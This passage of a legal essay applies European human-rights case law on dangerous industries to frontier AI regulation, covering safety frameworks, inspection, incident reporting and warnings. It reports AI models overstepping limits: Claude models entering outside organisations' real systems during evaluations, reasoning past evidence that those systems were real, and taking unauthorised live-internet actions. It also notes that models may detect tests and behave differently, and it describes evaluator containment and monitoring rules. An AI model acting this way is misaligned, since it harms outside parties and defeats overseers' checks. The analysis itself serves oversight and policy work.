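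### The diving companies' secret tables

In *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights considered an industry in which companies wrote the most important operating rule, the decompression table, and kept it confidential. The case concerned seven men who had dived for the oil industry in the North Sea during its "pioneer" period, from 1965 to 1990, and who all later received disability pensions. A decompression table sets how slowly a diver who has worked at depth must return to normal pressure. If the diver returns too quickly, gas bubbles can form in the body and cause decompression sickness, which may injure the brain and spine.

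Slow decompression tables cost money because they kept divers in a pressure chamber for longer, and oil companies often gave contracts to the diving company with the fastest table. Regulations from 1967 made Norway's Labour Inspection Authority responsible for approving decompression procedures, but at first it could not obtain the tables for saturation diving, in which divers live under pressure for days or weeks. In 1984 the Petroleum Directorate, which had taken over in 1978, compared most of the tables in use. The fastest brought a diver up from 1,000 feet almost a week sooner than the slowest, and was even faster than a table other companies used for serious emergencies. The directorate called the difference disturbing, but it does not seem to have told the divers. In 1991 it introduced standard tables based on the most cautious ones in the industry.

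Norway had tried much earlier to write tables of its own. In 1973 two navy volunteers took part in simulated dives in Germany, and a diving doctor later told an official inquiry that both had suffered permanent damage. In a 1986 report to the directorate, H.V. Hempleman said that proper trials would need resources on the scale of NASA's and advised great caution until someone had done the research. A state that wants to set the technical content itself may therefore lack the knowledge to do so safely.

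The Court applied the Öneryıldız formula and rejected Norway's argument that Article 2 could not apply because the divers were alive. Apart from the tables, it unanimously found no violation of Article 2 or Article 8, since the authorities had gone to some lengths to protect divers. On the tables, it found a violation of Article 8 by five votes to two, holding that Norway should have made the companies disclose their tables and told divers how the tables differed and why this worried the authorities. Norway could have done so when it authorised or inspected dives. The Court dealt with the tables under Article 8 because the main problem was long-term damage to health, not a sudden danger of death, and it unanimously saw no separate issue under Article 2.

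*Vilnes* therefore doesn't establish that a state must write the operating rules itself. The Court thought, with hindsight, that earlier action against fast tables would probably have removed a major cause of the risk, but it found a breach only in the failure to provide information. *ECtHR extends its case law on the right to information* (Verdonck, 2014) treats the judgment as a development of that right. The outcome gives some support to the deferential reading, because the rest of Norway's framework satisfied the Court even though the country had no public standard on a central safety question for about twenty-five years.

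Judge Nordén, whose dissent Judge Lorenzen joined, objected that even experts in diving medicine struggled to understand the tables, so divers would have gained little from seeing them. That difficulty seems a better argument for public control of the tables than for leaving them to the companies. A Norwegian appeal court had already said it was not reassuring that the directorate had left tables unreviewed because its staff did not understand them. Nordén's doubts about causation are stronger. Recorded cases of decompression sickness fell from forty in 1979 to fifteen in 1980, long before Norway had standard tables. After 1991, only four more cases were recorded up to 2002.

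Frontier AI developers resemble the diving companies in that they compete on speed and hold most of the information. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Diving companies whose tables required slower decompression were under much the same pressure. But a diver who knew about the tables could turn down a job, while a stranger harmed by a model has no such choice. Norway also authorised the dives, which probably led divers to think them safe, whereas no European authority authorises the training of frontier models. Laws that require published frameworks already provide some of the openness that Norway failed to secure, although a framework is a general policy, without the exact instructions of a decompression table.

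### Drug trials and chemical plants

In a drug trial, the state sets general safeguards and specialists write the detailed rules. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Traskunova v. Russia* (2022), examined the death of a woman with schizophrenia who had taken an experimental drug, asenapine, in two consecutive trials. Russian law required a federal agency to authorise such trials, and a ministerial decree set binding rules on consent and medical care. Each trial also had its own protocol, which the drug's sponsor normally drafts. Participants needed a full check-up before admission, and the plan for the first trial included heart tracings (ECGs) at six visits. An official ethics committee approved both trials.

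The Court found no fault with these rules as written. Russia lost because the doctors did not follow them. They apparently skipped the check-up and took no ECG until the day she fell into a coma. Her side effects during the first trial were a reason to keep her out of a second, but the doctors enrolled her again without examining her properly. The judges called it unacceptable that she had taken part in breach of Russia's own safeguards.

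*Traskunova* suggests that a state may leave the details of an experiment to specialists if the law sets basic safeguards and a public body approves the plan before work starts. It also suggests that a detailed rule can count against the state even when a private body drafted it. If a government orders developers to follow their own frameworks and one of them skips a test it promised, the Court might hold the government to that promise. Companies could respond by promising less. But the Court treated the trial rules as part of Russia's own system, and it might not treat a framework that no official had approved the same way.

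European law treats high-risk chemical plants in much the same way. Under the EU's Seveso rules on major accidents, the operator writes a safety report and a public authority examines it. The state must prohibit a plant from operating if its preventive measures are seriously deficient. So even for very dangerous activities, companies normally write their own safety plans, and a public authority decides whether those plans are good enough.

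### What safety frameworks have to contain

Safety frameworks tie safeguards to capability levels, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The laws differ in how much they specify about those levels, the tests for them and the safeguards.

In the EU, the Code of Practice supplies most of the detail behind the AI Act's duties. Signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They may go on developing, using or selling a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but must allow a safety margin for uncertainty. It must also give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, whereas the Norwegian inspectors at first could not read what companies had written.

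The Code is more exact about security. Its measures for protecting unreleased weights include encryption, tight access controls and background checks on staff who could reach them. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives. This is fairly close to the Turkish rule on gas, which fixed what the operator had to achieve and part of the method. But a company that hasn't signed the Code can meet the Act's broadly worded requirements in another way. Under the Act, a harmonised European standard is expected to replace the Code in time.

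California's law, by contrast, lists the topics a framework must cover and leaves most of the content to the company. A large developer must describe its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards and how it secures unreleased model weights. It must also describe how it manages risks from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model will get around human oversight. It must explain how it incorporates national and international standards, but the law doesn't prescribe which ones. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within thirty days. It can therefore lawfully lower its own standard if it explains why. New York and Illinois broadly follow the same pattern. The New York legislature's original text would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's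 amendments removed the prohibition.

Australia seems likely to rely more on public standards. On 10 November 2026 its government announced six duties for frontier companies, described in EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Companies would have to have security controls during development and deployment, take responsibility for managing serious risks from their models, allow independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish frameworks, and comply with standards as these change with the technology. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also mentions risk assessments. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said legislation would set strong standards for all frontier companies operating in the country, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*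 (2026). The government has set no date for the bill, and it is unclear who would write the standards.

| Duty | EU Act and Code | California | Australian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The law imposes the duty and the Code sets the method. **The company** decides how much risk is acceptable. | The law requires a description. **The company** chooses the tests and thresholds. | The law would impose the duty. **A future standard** would probably fill in the content. |
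| Limits on internal use | The Code covers risks that arise before release. **The company** sets the limits. | The law requires a description. **The company** sets the limits. | The government has announced no specific limits. |
| Containment during tests | **The Code** lists isolated computing environments, mainly to stop models copying themselves out or committing sabotage. | The law has no specific rule. **The company** decides. | **A future standard** might cover this as a security control. |
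| Protection of weights | The law requires adequate security. **The Code** lists measures, and the company may use equivalents. | The law requires a description. **The company** chooses the measures. | The law would require security controls. **A future standard** would probably define them. |

California's approach looks weak on the demanding reading of the list, because a rule about what a company must describe does not obviously govern what the company does. The law's defenders can answer that the company must also follow what it publishes, so it is bound by a rule. The strength of that rule depends on what the company chose to put in it.

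### Tests that reached real systems

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is part of operating it, and in 2026 tests at several companies went wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth on 9 September. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of these incidents is known to have endangered anyone's life, so they would not breach Article 2, but they are evidence of how well company-written operating rules work.

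Anthropic says it could have found the problem sooner if someone had checked every route to the internet beforehand and monitored the tests as they ran. It started looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 test runs. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. The review missed some records, and Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, while preparing material for an independent investigation.

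Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a general security effort that began in April. The company cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, where it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. The models also ran without their usual cyber safeguards in these evaluations, so that evaluators could see their full capabilities.

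In August Anthropic wrote the kind of rules that a regulator might have written earlier, and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. By default, a test must run in an isolated environment with no internet access, and someone must verify the isolation before each evaluation. Evaluators should first have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because a model given an impossible task often looks for another way to finish it. They should state the limits as orders, not as claims about the environment that may be false. A monitor should follow each run and, if the model goes out of bounds, alert a human and end the exercise.

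These rules are at least as specific as a requirement to install gas drains, and Anthropic produced them in about a month, far faster than most legislatures could. That supports letting companies write the rules. But Anthropic wrote these after the incidents, and they bind only its own partners, who had to agree to them. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By the end of August it also blamed the models, for recklessness and for reasoning their way past evidence that the systems were real. Rules based only on the July account might have covered the open connection but not the models' conduct.

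No existing law seems to have squarely covered these tests, and Anthropic's July account mentions none. The AI Act's duty to mitigate risks that arise from development is probably broad enough to cover a badly contained test, at least if the company sells the model in the EU. The Act's cybersecurity duty fits less well because it protects the model from outsiders, and these incidents were intrusions by models against outsiders. The Code's measures on isolated environments are aimed mainly at models that copy themselves out or deliberately try to escape, and Anthropic found that none of the models in the first three incidents had done either. In California, coverage depends largely on what Anthropic promised in its own framework. The law requires that framework to address catastrophic risks, meaning more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and these intrusions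 fell far below that threshold.

Laws against hacking exist almost everywhere, but they usually require a person to have intended the intrusion. Like the general law of negligence that supplemented the Turkish waste rules, they might allow a court to punish someone afterwards, but they don't require anyone to check the connection before a test.

A separate incident involved a Convention state more directly. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. This time the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Because a public body ran the test, Britain could not treat the operating rules as a private company's business. If such a test ever led to a death, the institute's position would be closer to Istanbul City Council's than to the Norwegian inspectors'.

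### How a state could set the substance

The Norwegian tables show how a regulator can set the content of a rule without knowing more than the industry does. The Petroleum Directorate took the most cautious practice already in use and made it the standard for all companies. An AI regulator could do the same with containment, perhaps starting from Anthropic's rules for evaluators. A common standard would also reduce the pressure on companies to compromise on safety. In 1973 the Labour Inspection Authority predicted that if everyone had access to the tables, diving companies would compete more on training and reliable equipment. Anthropic now wants a verifiable mechanism to coordinate the pace of AI development across the industry, presumably in part because a company that slows down alone falls behind.

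But companies have less reason to adopt or publish strict practices if a regulator is likely to turn them into law. The strictest practice may also not be the safest. Anthropic accepts that some evaluations need internet access, and an unrealistic test could fail to reveal a dangerous ability. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by setting rules only on points that depend little on the state of the science, such as verifying a test environment before use. Companies could then choose the tests, subject to approval.

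It is much harder to justify letting companies decide how much risk to other people's lives is acceptable. California's law and the EU Code both largely do this, though in Europe the Commission can challenge a company's decision. A developer may know better than any official how likely its model is to cause harm, but that doesn't entitle it to decide what chance of death other people should bear, especially when it profits from taking the risk. Even a deferential court would probably want a public authority to have made this decision, or at least reviewed it.

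## What supervision has to consist of

After a public authority sets or approves a limit on risk, someone has to check whether the company keeps to it. This supervision is the last of the five stages on the Öneryıldız list. The Court decided its main supervision cases under Article 2 itself, so they need less adapting than the Article 8 cases on permits.

### Warnings that nobody had to act on

In paragraph 109 of *Öneryıldız*, the European Court of Human Rights found Turkey's framework defective because the rubbish tip had opened and operated in breach of technical standards, and because there was "no coherent supervisory system". Such a system should encourage those responsible to protect the public, and should make the authorities cooperate so that a risk they have been told about does not grow until it endangers lives.

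At Ümraniye the authorities mostly worked against each other. The Prime Minister's Environment Office apparently could not compel the councils to fix the tip, and the city council opposed the Office's recommendation. The councils tried to have the experts' report set aside, and the Court saw these attempts as signs of "a conflict of powers between different authorities, or indeed delaying tactics". After the explosion the district council told the press that it had been "hammering at all possible doors for four years". The prosecutor's experts assigned a quarter of the liability to each of the two councils and an eighth to the Ministry of the Environment.

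In *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found much the same faults at a reservoir in Vladivostok. On 7 August 2001, during exceptional rain, the reservoir had to release water because the dam might otherwise have broken. The water ran down the Pionerskaya river as a wave. Debris, bridges and unauthorised buildings partly blocked the channel and made the flood worse.

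The company that ran the reservoir had warned the city in June 1999 that it might have to release water. That September the city's emergency commission noted that nobody had cleared the river, although the question came up every year. It estimated that a large release could flood fifteen square kilometres, where more than 5,000 people lived, and it called for a clear channel and a working alarm. About five weeks before the flood, another city report described the channel as being in the same poor condition and recommended similar measures.

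Officials in Vladivostok had inspected the river and described the danger well, but they had no clear rule about who was responsible for removing it. A local court found that responsibilities were not divided between the levels of government, which let officials pass the problem to one another. The Strasbourg court held that Russia had no coherent supervisory system and had not shown sufficient coordination. It saw no excessive burden on the authorities, because they only needed to carry out their own decisions.

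The commission may also have made a mistake. It asked for a channel that could carry 30 to 40 cubic metres of water a second, but the reservoir's spillways could release 400. The Court said only that the lower figure remained unclear. If that figure was wrong, clearing the river as ordered might not have prevented the flood. Paragraph 90 of *Öneryıldız* requires procedures for finding errors by those responsible "at different levels", which presumably includes the supervisors.

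### A duty to inspect that nobody could define

The leading case on inspection is *Cevrioğlu v. Turkey* (2016). The applicant's son drowned in a water-filled hole beside a private building under construction in a residential area. Turkish regulations required employers to fence building sites and mark hazards, but nobody had enclosed this site. The municipality had issued the building permit, and the hole had been there for at least two months. Turkey argued that the owner alone was responsible, and that the municipality's duty to cover holes on building sites applied only to natural holes.

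The Court agreed that the owner was primarily responsible, but held that safety rules would be "illusory in the absence of an adequate mechanism of inspection". It had asked the Turkish government what law and practice governed the inspection of building sites and received no answer, so it looked for the rules itself. It found a general provision that the state should inspect workplaces and a regulation requiring frequent inspection of "dangerous work". Neither defined dangerous work or set out how to inspect it. Experts in the Turkish proceedings had disagreed about the municipality's duty. One thought it had to inspect periodically, another thought it had to act only when it knew of a fault, and a third mentioned no duty to inspect. The Court concluded that Turkey had no "precise and compelling supervisory obligation" that worked in practice.

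The Court accepted that proper inspection would have made it more likely that someone found and corrected the faults, and did not require proof that it would have saved the applicant's son. This is easier to show than the direct link to harm that the Court required in the hospital cases. However, the duty is one of means, so a state that inspects competently and still misses something has probably done enough. The Court recalled an earlier case in which Luxembourg was not held liable for a demolition accident because its system of regulation functioned effectively.

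In *Cevrioğlu*, the Court accepted that a state may do without strict inspection when an activity is limited in nature and extent, the risk is not imminent, and the state therefore has a wider margin. A government might argue that frontier AI qualifies because experts disagree about when, or whether, it will cause a catastrophe, but it would struggle to show that the activity is limited in extent. The Court treated building sites strictly because they endanger the general public, including children, as well as workers who understand the risks. A widely used model reaches far more people than a building site does, and most of them know very little about how it works.

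A later Turkish case, *Erdal Muhammet Arslan and Others v. Türkiye* (2023), extended the duty to buildings already in use. According to the European Court of Human Rights guide to environmental case law, the local authorities that issue building permits have the main responsibility for preventing earthquake damage, and national authorities must supervise and inspect existing buildings. In a related case, the Constitutional Court of Turkey recorded that an earthquake of magnitude 7.2 struck Van province on 23 October 2011, followed by one of magnitude 5.6 on 9 November. The Bayram Hotel collapsed, killing 24 people.

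The hotel's operator had added extensions without permission and stayed open after the first earthquake weakened the structure. A Turkish administrative court found that the ministry and the municipality had not properly inspected the hotel's construction, and that the disaster agency had not inspected the building in time after the first earthquake. Even so, Turkish Minute's *ECtHR rules no violation of right to life in 2011 Turkey earthquake* reports that the Strasbourg judges unanimously found no violation of Article 2. The Turkish courts had already awarded the family about €72,000 and convicted the operator. Because the state won despite its inspection failures, the case is weaker authority than *Cevrioğlu*. It still shows why one approval is not enough, since a building changes when its owner adds to it, just as a model does when its developer retrains it or connects it to new tools.

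### Four requirements

The Court has not set out a test for supervision, but these cases suggest one with four parts.

- *Legal powers.* A supervisor can see the site and the records, and can make the operator correct what is wrong. The Environment Office in Turkey seems to have had only the power to recommend.
- *Actual inspections.* The law says who inspects and when, and officials then do it. Turkey lost *Cevrioğlu* on both counts.
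- *Coordination.* Each task belongs to an identifiable body, and warnings reach someone who has to act on them. Vladivostok had plenty of warnings but no such body.
- *Procedures that find errors.* Somebody looks for faults in the whole arrangement, including mistakes by the supervisors.

The demanding reading of the list requires a state to have all four, while the deferential reading might let it make up for infrequent inspections with, for example, very good incident reports. But in *Cevrioğlu* the Court ruled against a state that had carried out no inspection, even though it repeated that states may choose their means.

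### Whether inspections prevent accidents

The judges in *Cevrioğlu* assumed that inspections make people safer. The best-known test of that assumption is *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012). California chose some workplaces in high-injury industries for inspection at random, and the paper compares 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that inspectors had not visited. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. It found no evidence that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

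The study's design is somewhat weaker than its title suggests. According to the US Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the researchers did not know the full set of firms from which the state had drawn its random sample, so they could not simply compare the firms that were drawn with those that were not. Instead they matched each inspected firm with one in the same industry and region, and compared how injuries changed over time in the two groups. This removes trends that affect a whole industry, but other differences between the groups could have influenced the result. The review rates the causal evidence as moderate.

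The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a proper lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect, from 13,251 with unusually high injury rates. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). About a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected in that time and about a quarter of the others were, which probably made the effect look smaller. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection in the same programme reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. Together, the studies make it likely that inspections prevent some ordinary injuries, though perhaps not many.

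These studies show almost nothing about rare disasters. The California study had 5,593 observations, each covering one firm for one year. If a catastrophic accident happens once in 10,000 such years, a sample of that size will contain about half an accident on average, and no statistical method could tell whether inspections had made one less likely. We also can't assume that a firm with few minor injuries is safe from large accidents, since a guard rail prevents falls but does nothing about pressure in a reactor. Elliott (2007) looked for a connection between the two at American chemical facilities and found only weak evidence of one.

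For AI, these studies support the general idea that companies behave better when someone may check on them, but they do not show which checks would prevent a model from helping to cause a mass killing. A government would have to justify those checks from an understanding of how such a disaster might happen, as engineers did with methane.

### The EU's AI Office

On paper, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, easily passes the first part of the test. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and other information. If these are not enough to check compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.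 A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a risk.

The second part is more doubtful, because the Act allows the office to evaluate models but doesn't require it to, or set how often it should. In *Cevrioğlu*, the experts similarly could not agree whether the municipality had to inspect regularly or only when it learned of a problem. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, and four months is too short to show whether it will use them regularly. A court hearing a complaint about a death would want to know which models officials had examined. The office could make its position much safer by publishing a schedule for evaluating every new model above the threshold, with another evaluation after any serious incident.

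Coordination could be a problem too, because the AI Office supervises models while national authorities supervise most of the products that other companies build with them. Suppose a hospital in Spain reports that an AI product gave dangerous advice, and the fault is in the underlying model. The Spanish authority may not be able to correct the model, and the AI Office may not know about the hospital's report. The Act provides for the two levels to help each other, and developers must report serious incidents to the office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. These rules are better than any Vladivostok had, but they depend on officials recognising which warnings to pass on.

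### Britain's institute without powers

Britain has the opposite weakness. The AI Security Institute has staff who can and do test frontier models, but a company that refuses it access breaks no law. If the institute finds something alarming, it can tell the company and the government, much as the Environment Office could write to the authorities in Istanbul.

The institute seems to look for its own mistakes, since it disclosed the August incident in its own testing. That counts in its favour under the fourth requirement. But this cannot make up for the missing powers, because an inspector who depends on the companies' goodwill has reason to avoid offending them.

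Parliament could create some supervisory powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill amends 2018 regulations that already let regulators inspect operators of essential services, and its clause on AI companies could bring developers under similar supervision. Whether that would satisfy *Cevrioğlu* depends on whether the final text requires a named body to inspect and specifies when. Another limitation is that inspectors would look mainly for weak security.

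The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's proposals on access, independent verification and incident reporting would provide more of the supervision required. The single regulator that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants might solve the coordination problem. One objection is that companies share information with the institute partly because it cannot punish them, and might become less open if it could. Britain has dealt with this in aviation by having the Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigate accidents to learn from them, while a separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, makes and enforces the rules. The institute could similarly remain a scientific body and pass serious findings to a regulator with legal powers.

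The lack of inspection powers could come up in a British court well before any case reaches Strasbourg. The UK Inquest Law Blog's *More Art 2 Inquests required after public bodies’ regulatory failures?* reads *Cevrioğlu* as confirming that Article 2 covers failures in a state's oversight of private companies. On that reading, a coroner may have to hold a fuller inquest if there are arguable grounds to suspect that proper regulation would have reduced the risk of a death. If an AI model were involved in a death, the coroner might well ask who had the power to inspect it.

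### Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

A state doesn't have to employ every inspector itself. In *Cevrioğlu* the Court relied on a code of practice from the International Labour Organization, under which the authority should provide inspection services or "satisfy itself that appropriate inspection is carried out". The code gives reasonable support to outside audits such as the one Illinois requires, and to the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, provided a public body checks the auditors' work.

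An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may be too lenient for fear of losing a client. Anthropic's draft bill would forbid a fee that depends on the result, but the auditor could still be hoping for next year's contract. To reduce this risk, a regulator could assign auditors to companies, or repeat a random sample of audits and withdraw the licence of any auditor whose work was poor.

Incident reports bring in information between inspections. The deadlines are fairly short:

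| Rules | When a developer must report |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within ten days for a death |
| California | Within fifteen days, or within a day if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | Within seventy-two hours |

How a law defines a reportable incident matters more than how soon the incident must be reported. California's definition includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The intrusions that Anthropic disclosed this summer injured nobody, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so the company probably had no duty to report them in California. But a supervisor needs to hear about such near misses, because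 they reveal faults before anyone dies. The rules should cover any case in which a model gets into an outside system without permission, whether or not it does damage.

A regulator also cannot assume that a lack of reported incidents means a firm is safe. American workplace inspectors once used firms' self-reported injury rates to choose where to make planned visits. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, a 2013 post, criticizes this method for sending inspectors to many fully compliant firms and away from dangerous ones with inaccurate records. AI developers may also under-report unintentionally, as Anthropic's late discovery of its models' intrusions shows.

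Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has chosen not to report. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors, and the AI Office runs a confidential channel for them. California's frontier AI law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. Other employees who notice a danger have to rely on the state's more general whistleblower law.

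Even with good protection, an employee has to decide that something is wrong and take a personal risk by saying so. At Ümraniye, the closest equivalent to a whistleblower was the district council, which had lawyers and a mayor but still could not get the rubbish tip closed. An employee's report is useful only if someone who receives it has the power and the duty to investigate.

### When the company knows more than the inspector

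A developer nearly always knows more about its model than any official does, because it has the training data, the results of failed experiments and the records of how its own staff use the model. An inspector who sees only what the company selects may approve a dangerous model in good faith. Models also sometimes detect when they are being tested and behave differently, a problem that building inspectors never face.

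Supporters of outside evaluation reply that specialists can close part of this gap, and the Ümraniye case is some evidence for this. On 24 April 1991 the Turkish court appointed three experts, none of whom ran a rubbish tip: a professor of environmental engineering, a land registry official and a forensic doctor. Thirteen days later they delivered their warning about the methane. However, an evaluator of a new model has no comparably settled science to rely on.

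Outside evaluators can do considerably more if they can test versions of the model without its usual safeguards, read the company's own test results and have enough time before release to investigate anything odd. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have continuing access to unredacted records, which is much better than a brief trial of a finished product. A public authority also has an advantage over every developer because it can compare them all, as Norway's Petroleum Directorate did with the diving companies' decompression tables.

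Evaluators also create risks. An outside partner built the tests in which Anthropic's models reached real systems. Wider access to a model's weights gives thieves more places to steal them from. Few people have the right skills, so evaluators and developers often hire from each other and may share the same blind spots.

The law can shift some of the burden back to the developer. A regulator could require a safety case like a nuclear operator's and look for gaps in it, which takes less inside knowledge than discovering every danger itself. The regulator could also examine a random sample of the company's internal test records each month, so the company could not know in advance which records it would have to show. Johnson and colleagues estimate that American inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces according to the harm they expected to avert, but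 AI regulators do not yet have the accident history to make such predictions.

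## Practical protection and information for people at risk

A fault found during an inspection remains dangerous until someone repairs it. Paragraph 90 of *Öneryıldız* therefore requires rules that compel practical measures, including informing the public. The Court's decisions show what a government must do beyond passing a law, and how good the protection must be.

### Drains, a dam and disposable masks

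Paragraph 107 of *Öneryıldız* provides a test for such measures. The European Court of Human Rights asked whether a gas-extraction system was within the authorities' powers, suitable and affordable. Turkey had argued that it had left the slum standing for humanitarian reasons, but the court replied that extracting the gas would have served those reasons much better. Öneryıldız's lawyer had told the court that ventilation shafts would have been enough, and the local council did install air ducts after the disaster.

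*Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) concerned Tyrnauz, a town in the Caucasus where mudslides were a regular summer hazard. A slide in 1999 damaged the dam that held back the mud. That August the Mountain Institute, the agency monitoring the slopes, asked the regional government to repair the dam and set up a warning system. In January 2000 it advised that observation posts in the mountains were indispensable even if the dam could not be repaired, and on 7 July it asked for the posts again. Nobody had funded the repairs or set up the posts when the mud reached the town eleven days later. It killed eight people over the following week.

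Russia argued that no engineering work could have stopped such a large mudslide at short notice. Because states may choose their means, the Court asked what else Russia had done to protect the town. Russia described only the dam and a mud channel, which it had failed to maintain. The Court concluded that the authorities had discretion over which measures to take but took none before the disaster. It also noted that money for rebuilding became available within months of the deaths, which suggested that Russia could have found it earlier.

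The Court rejected the residents' claims for their ruined flats because a repaired dam might not have saved the buildings and a warning certainly would not have, although a warning could have saved the people inside. A state that cannot afford or design complete protection may therefore still have to provide a cheaper measure that gives people time to escape.

In *Brincat*, Malta gave shipyard workers some protection, but not enough. The only practical measure the Court could identify was the distribution of masks, on dates the government could not specify. In an earlier Maltese case, experts had found the masks inadequate and behind the scientific knowledge of the time. Regulations from 1987 required employers to test workroom air for harmful fibres, but they did not mention asbestos, and Malta did not show that anyone had carried out a test. By the time Malta introduced legislation specific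 to asbestos, the workers had left the yard or were about to leave.

Malta also argued that the dangers of asbestos became known internationally only in the late 1970s. The Court held that the government knew or ought to have known of them from the early 1970s, because medical journals had discussed them for decades and Maltese law required the head of public health to keep up with such research. International labour standards on asbestos followed only in 1986. A government therefore can't wait for an international standard on AI before taking notice of published research.

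Under these tests, officials cannot be blamed for failing to use powers they lack, but the state can still be responsible for not giving them those powers. The legislature is part of the state, and the framework duty requires it to make protective measures compulsory. In *Budayeva* the Court even described the neglect of the dam and the warning system as a failure to establish a proper framework. Britain therefore could not expect to defend itself by arguing that Parliament had never given anyone the power to halt a dangerous model.

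### When a state has to warn people

An early case, *L.C.B. v. the United Kingdom* (1998), set a fairly high threshold for requiring states to volunteer information. The applicant's father had been an air force catering assistant at four British nuclear tests on Christmas Island in 1957 and 1958. She was born in 1966 and developed leukaemia about four years later. She complained that the authorities had never warned her parents, and that a warning could have led to earlier diagnosis and treatment.

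The Court held that Britain had to volunteer advice only if it had seemed likely at the time that her father's exposure might create a real risk to her health. Radiation measurements from the island had given officials reason to think he was safe. The evidence also did not establish that a father's exposure could cause leukaemia in a child conceived later. The Court unanimously found no violation. It said it was "perhaps arguable" that a state with reason to fear such an illness must tell the family even if the information would not help them, but did not decide the point.

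Nobody had measured the father's own dose. The Court had no jurisdiction over that failure, partly because it happened before Britain accepted individual complaints in 1966. Read alone, *L.C.B.* could encourage governments not to investigate risks, because a government that never investigates has little to disclose.

*Cannavacciuolo* removes much of that incentive. As FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* (2025) explains, the Court held that Italy had to assess the pollution, investigate its effects on health, combat the illegal dumping and give residents timely information about the risks. Early studies had raised credible concerns about threats to life, which was enough to require action. A parliamentary commission had reported on the dumping in 1997, but Italy took most of its measures after 2013, when it declassified information about the pollution. The Court called the delay unacceptable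 and found the response unsystematic and uncoordinated.

By contrast, FTB Chambers describes an English case about gas from a landfill site, in which the Court of Appeal found no breach because the regulator had not yet had time to consider new health advice. A government that has just learned of a danger gets some time to respond, but sixteen years is too long.

In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the Court found that the scale of the pollution called for "a comprehensive and accessible communication strategy", through which officials would tell the public about possible risks as well as proven ones. It also ordered Italy to adopt an overall strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform within two years of 30 April 2025, when the judgment became final.

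A state can't inform people about dangers it isn't monitoring. Without observation posts, officials in Tyrnauz raised the alarm only when the first wave of mud arrived. Some residents went home the next day, saw no sign telling them to stay away, and were there for the worst of the destruction. A state also can't assume that people already know the dangers. Malta argued that anyone in a shipyard would understand the hazards, and that handing out masks was a form of warning. The Court rejected both arguments.

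The Court held in paragraph 108 of *Öneryıldız* that information alone could not have excused Turkey, so even a good warning may not be enough. This is a serious problem for AI laws that consist mainly of duties to publish information.

### Safeguards and the power to stop a model

The safeguards that developers build into their models are probably the closest equivalent to a gas drain. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that scan questions and answers, and reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted customers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developer installs and how the developer tests them. He has a commercial interest in the idea that careful companies can make the risk very small. But if he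 is right, developers already have practical measures available, which is one of the things the Court looks for.

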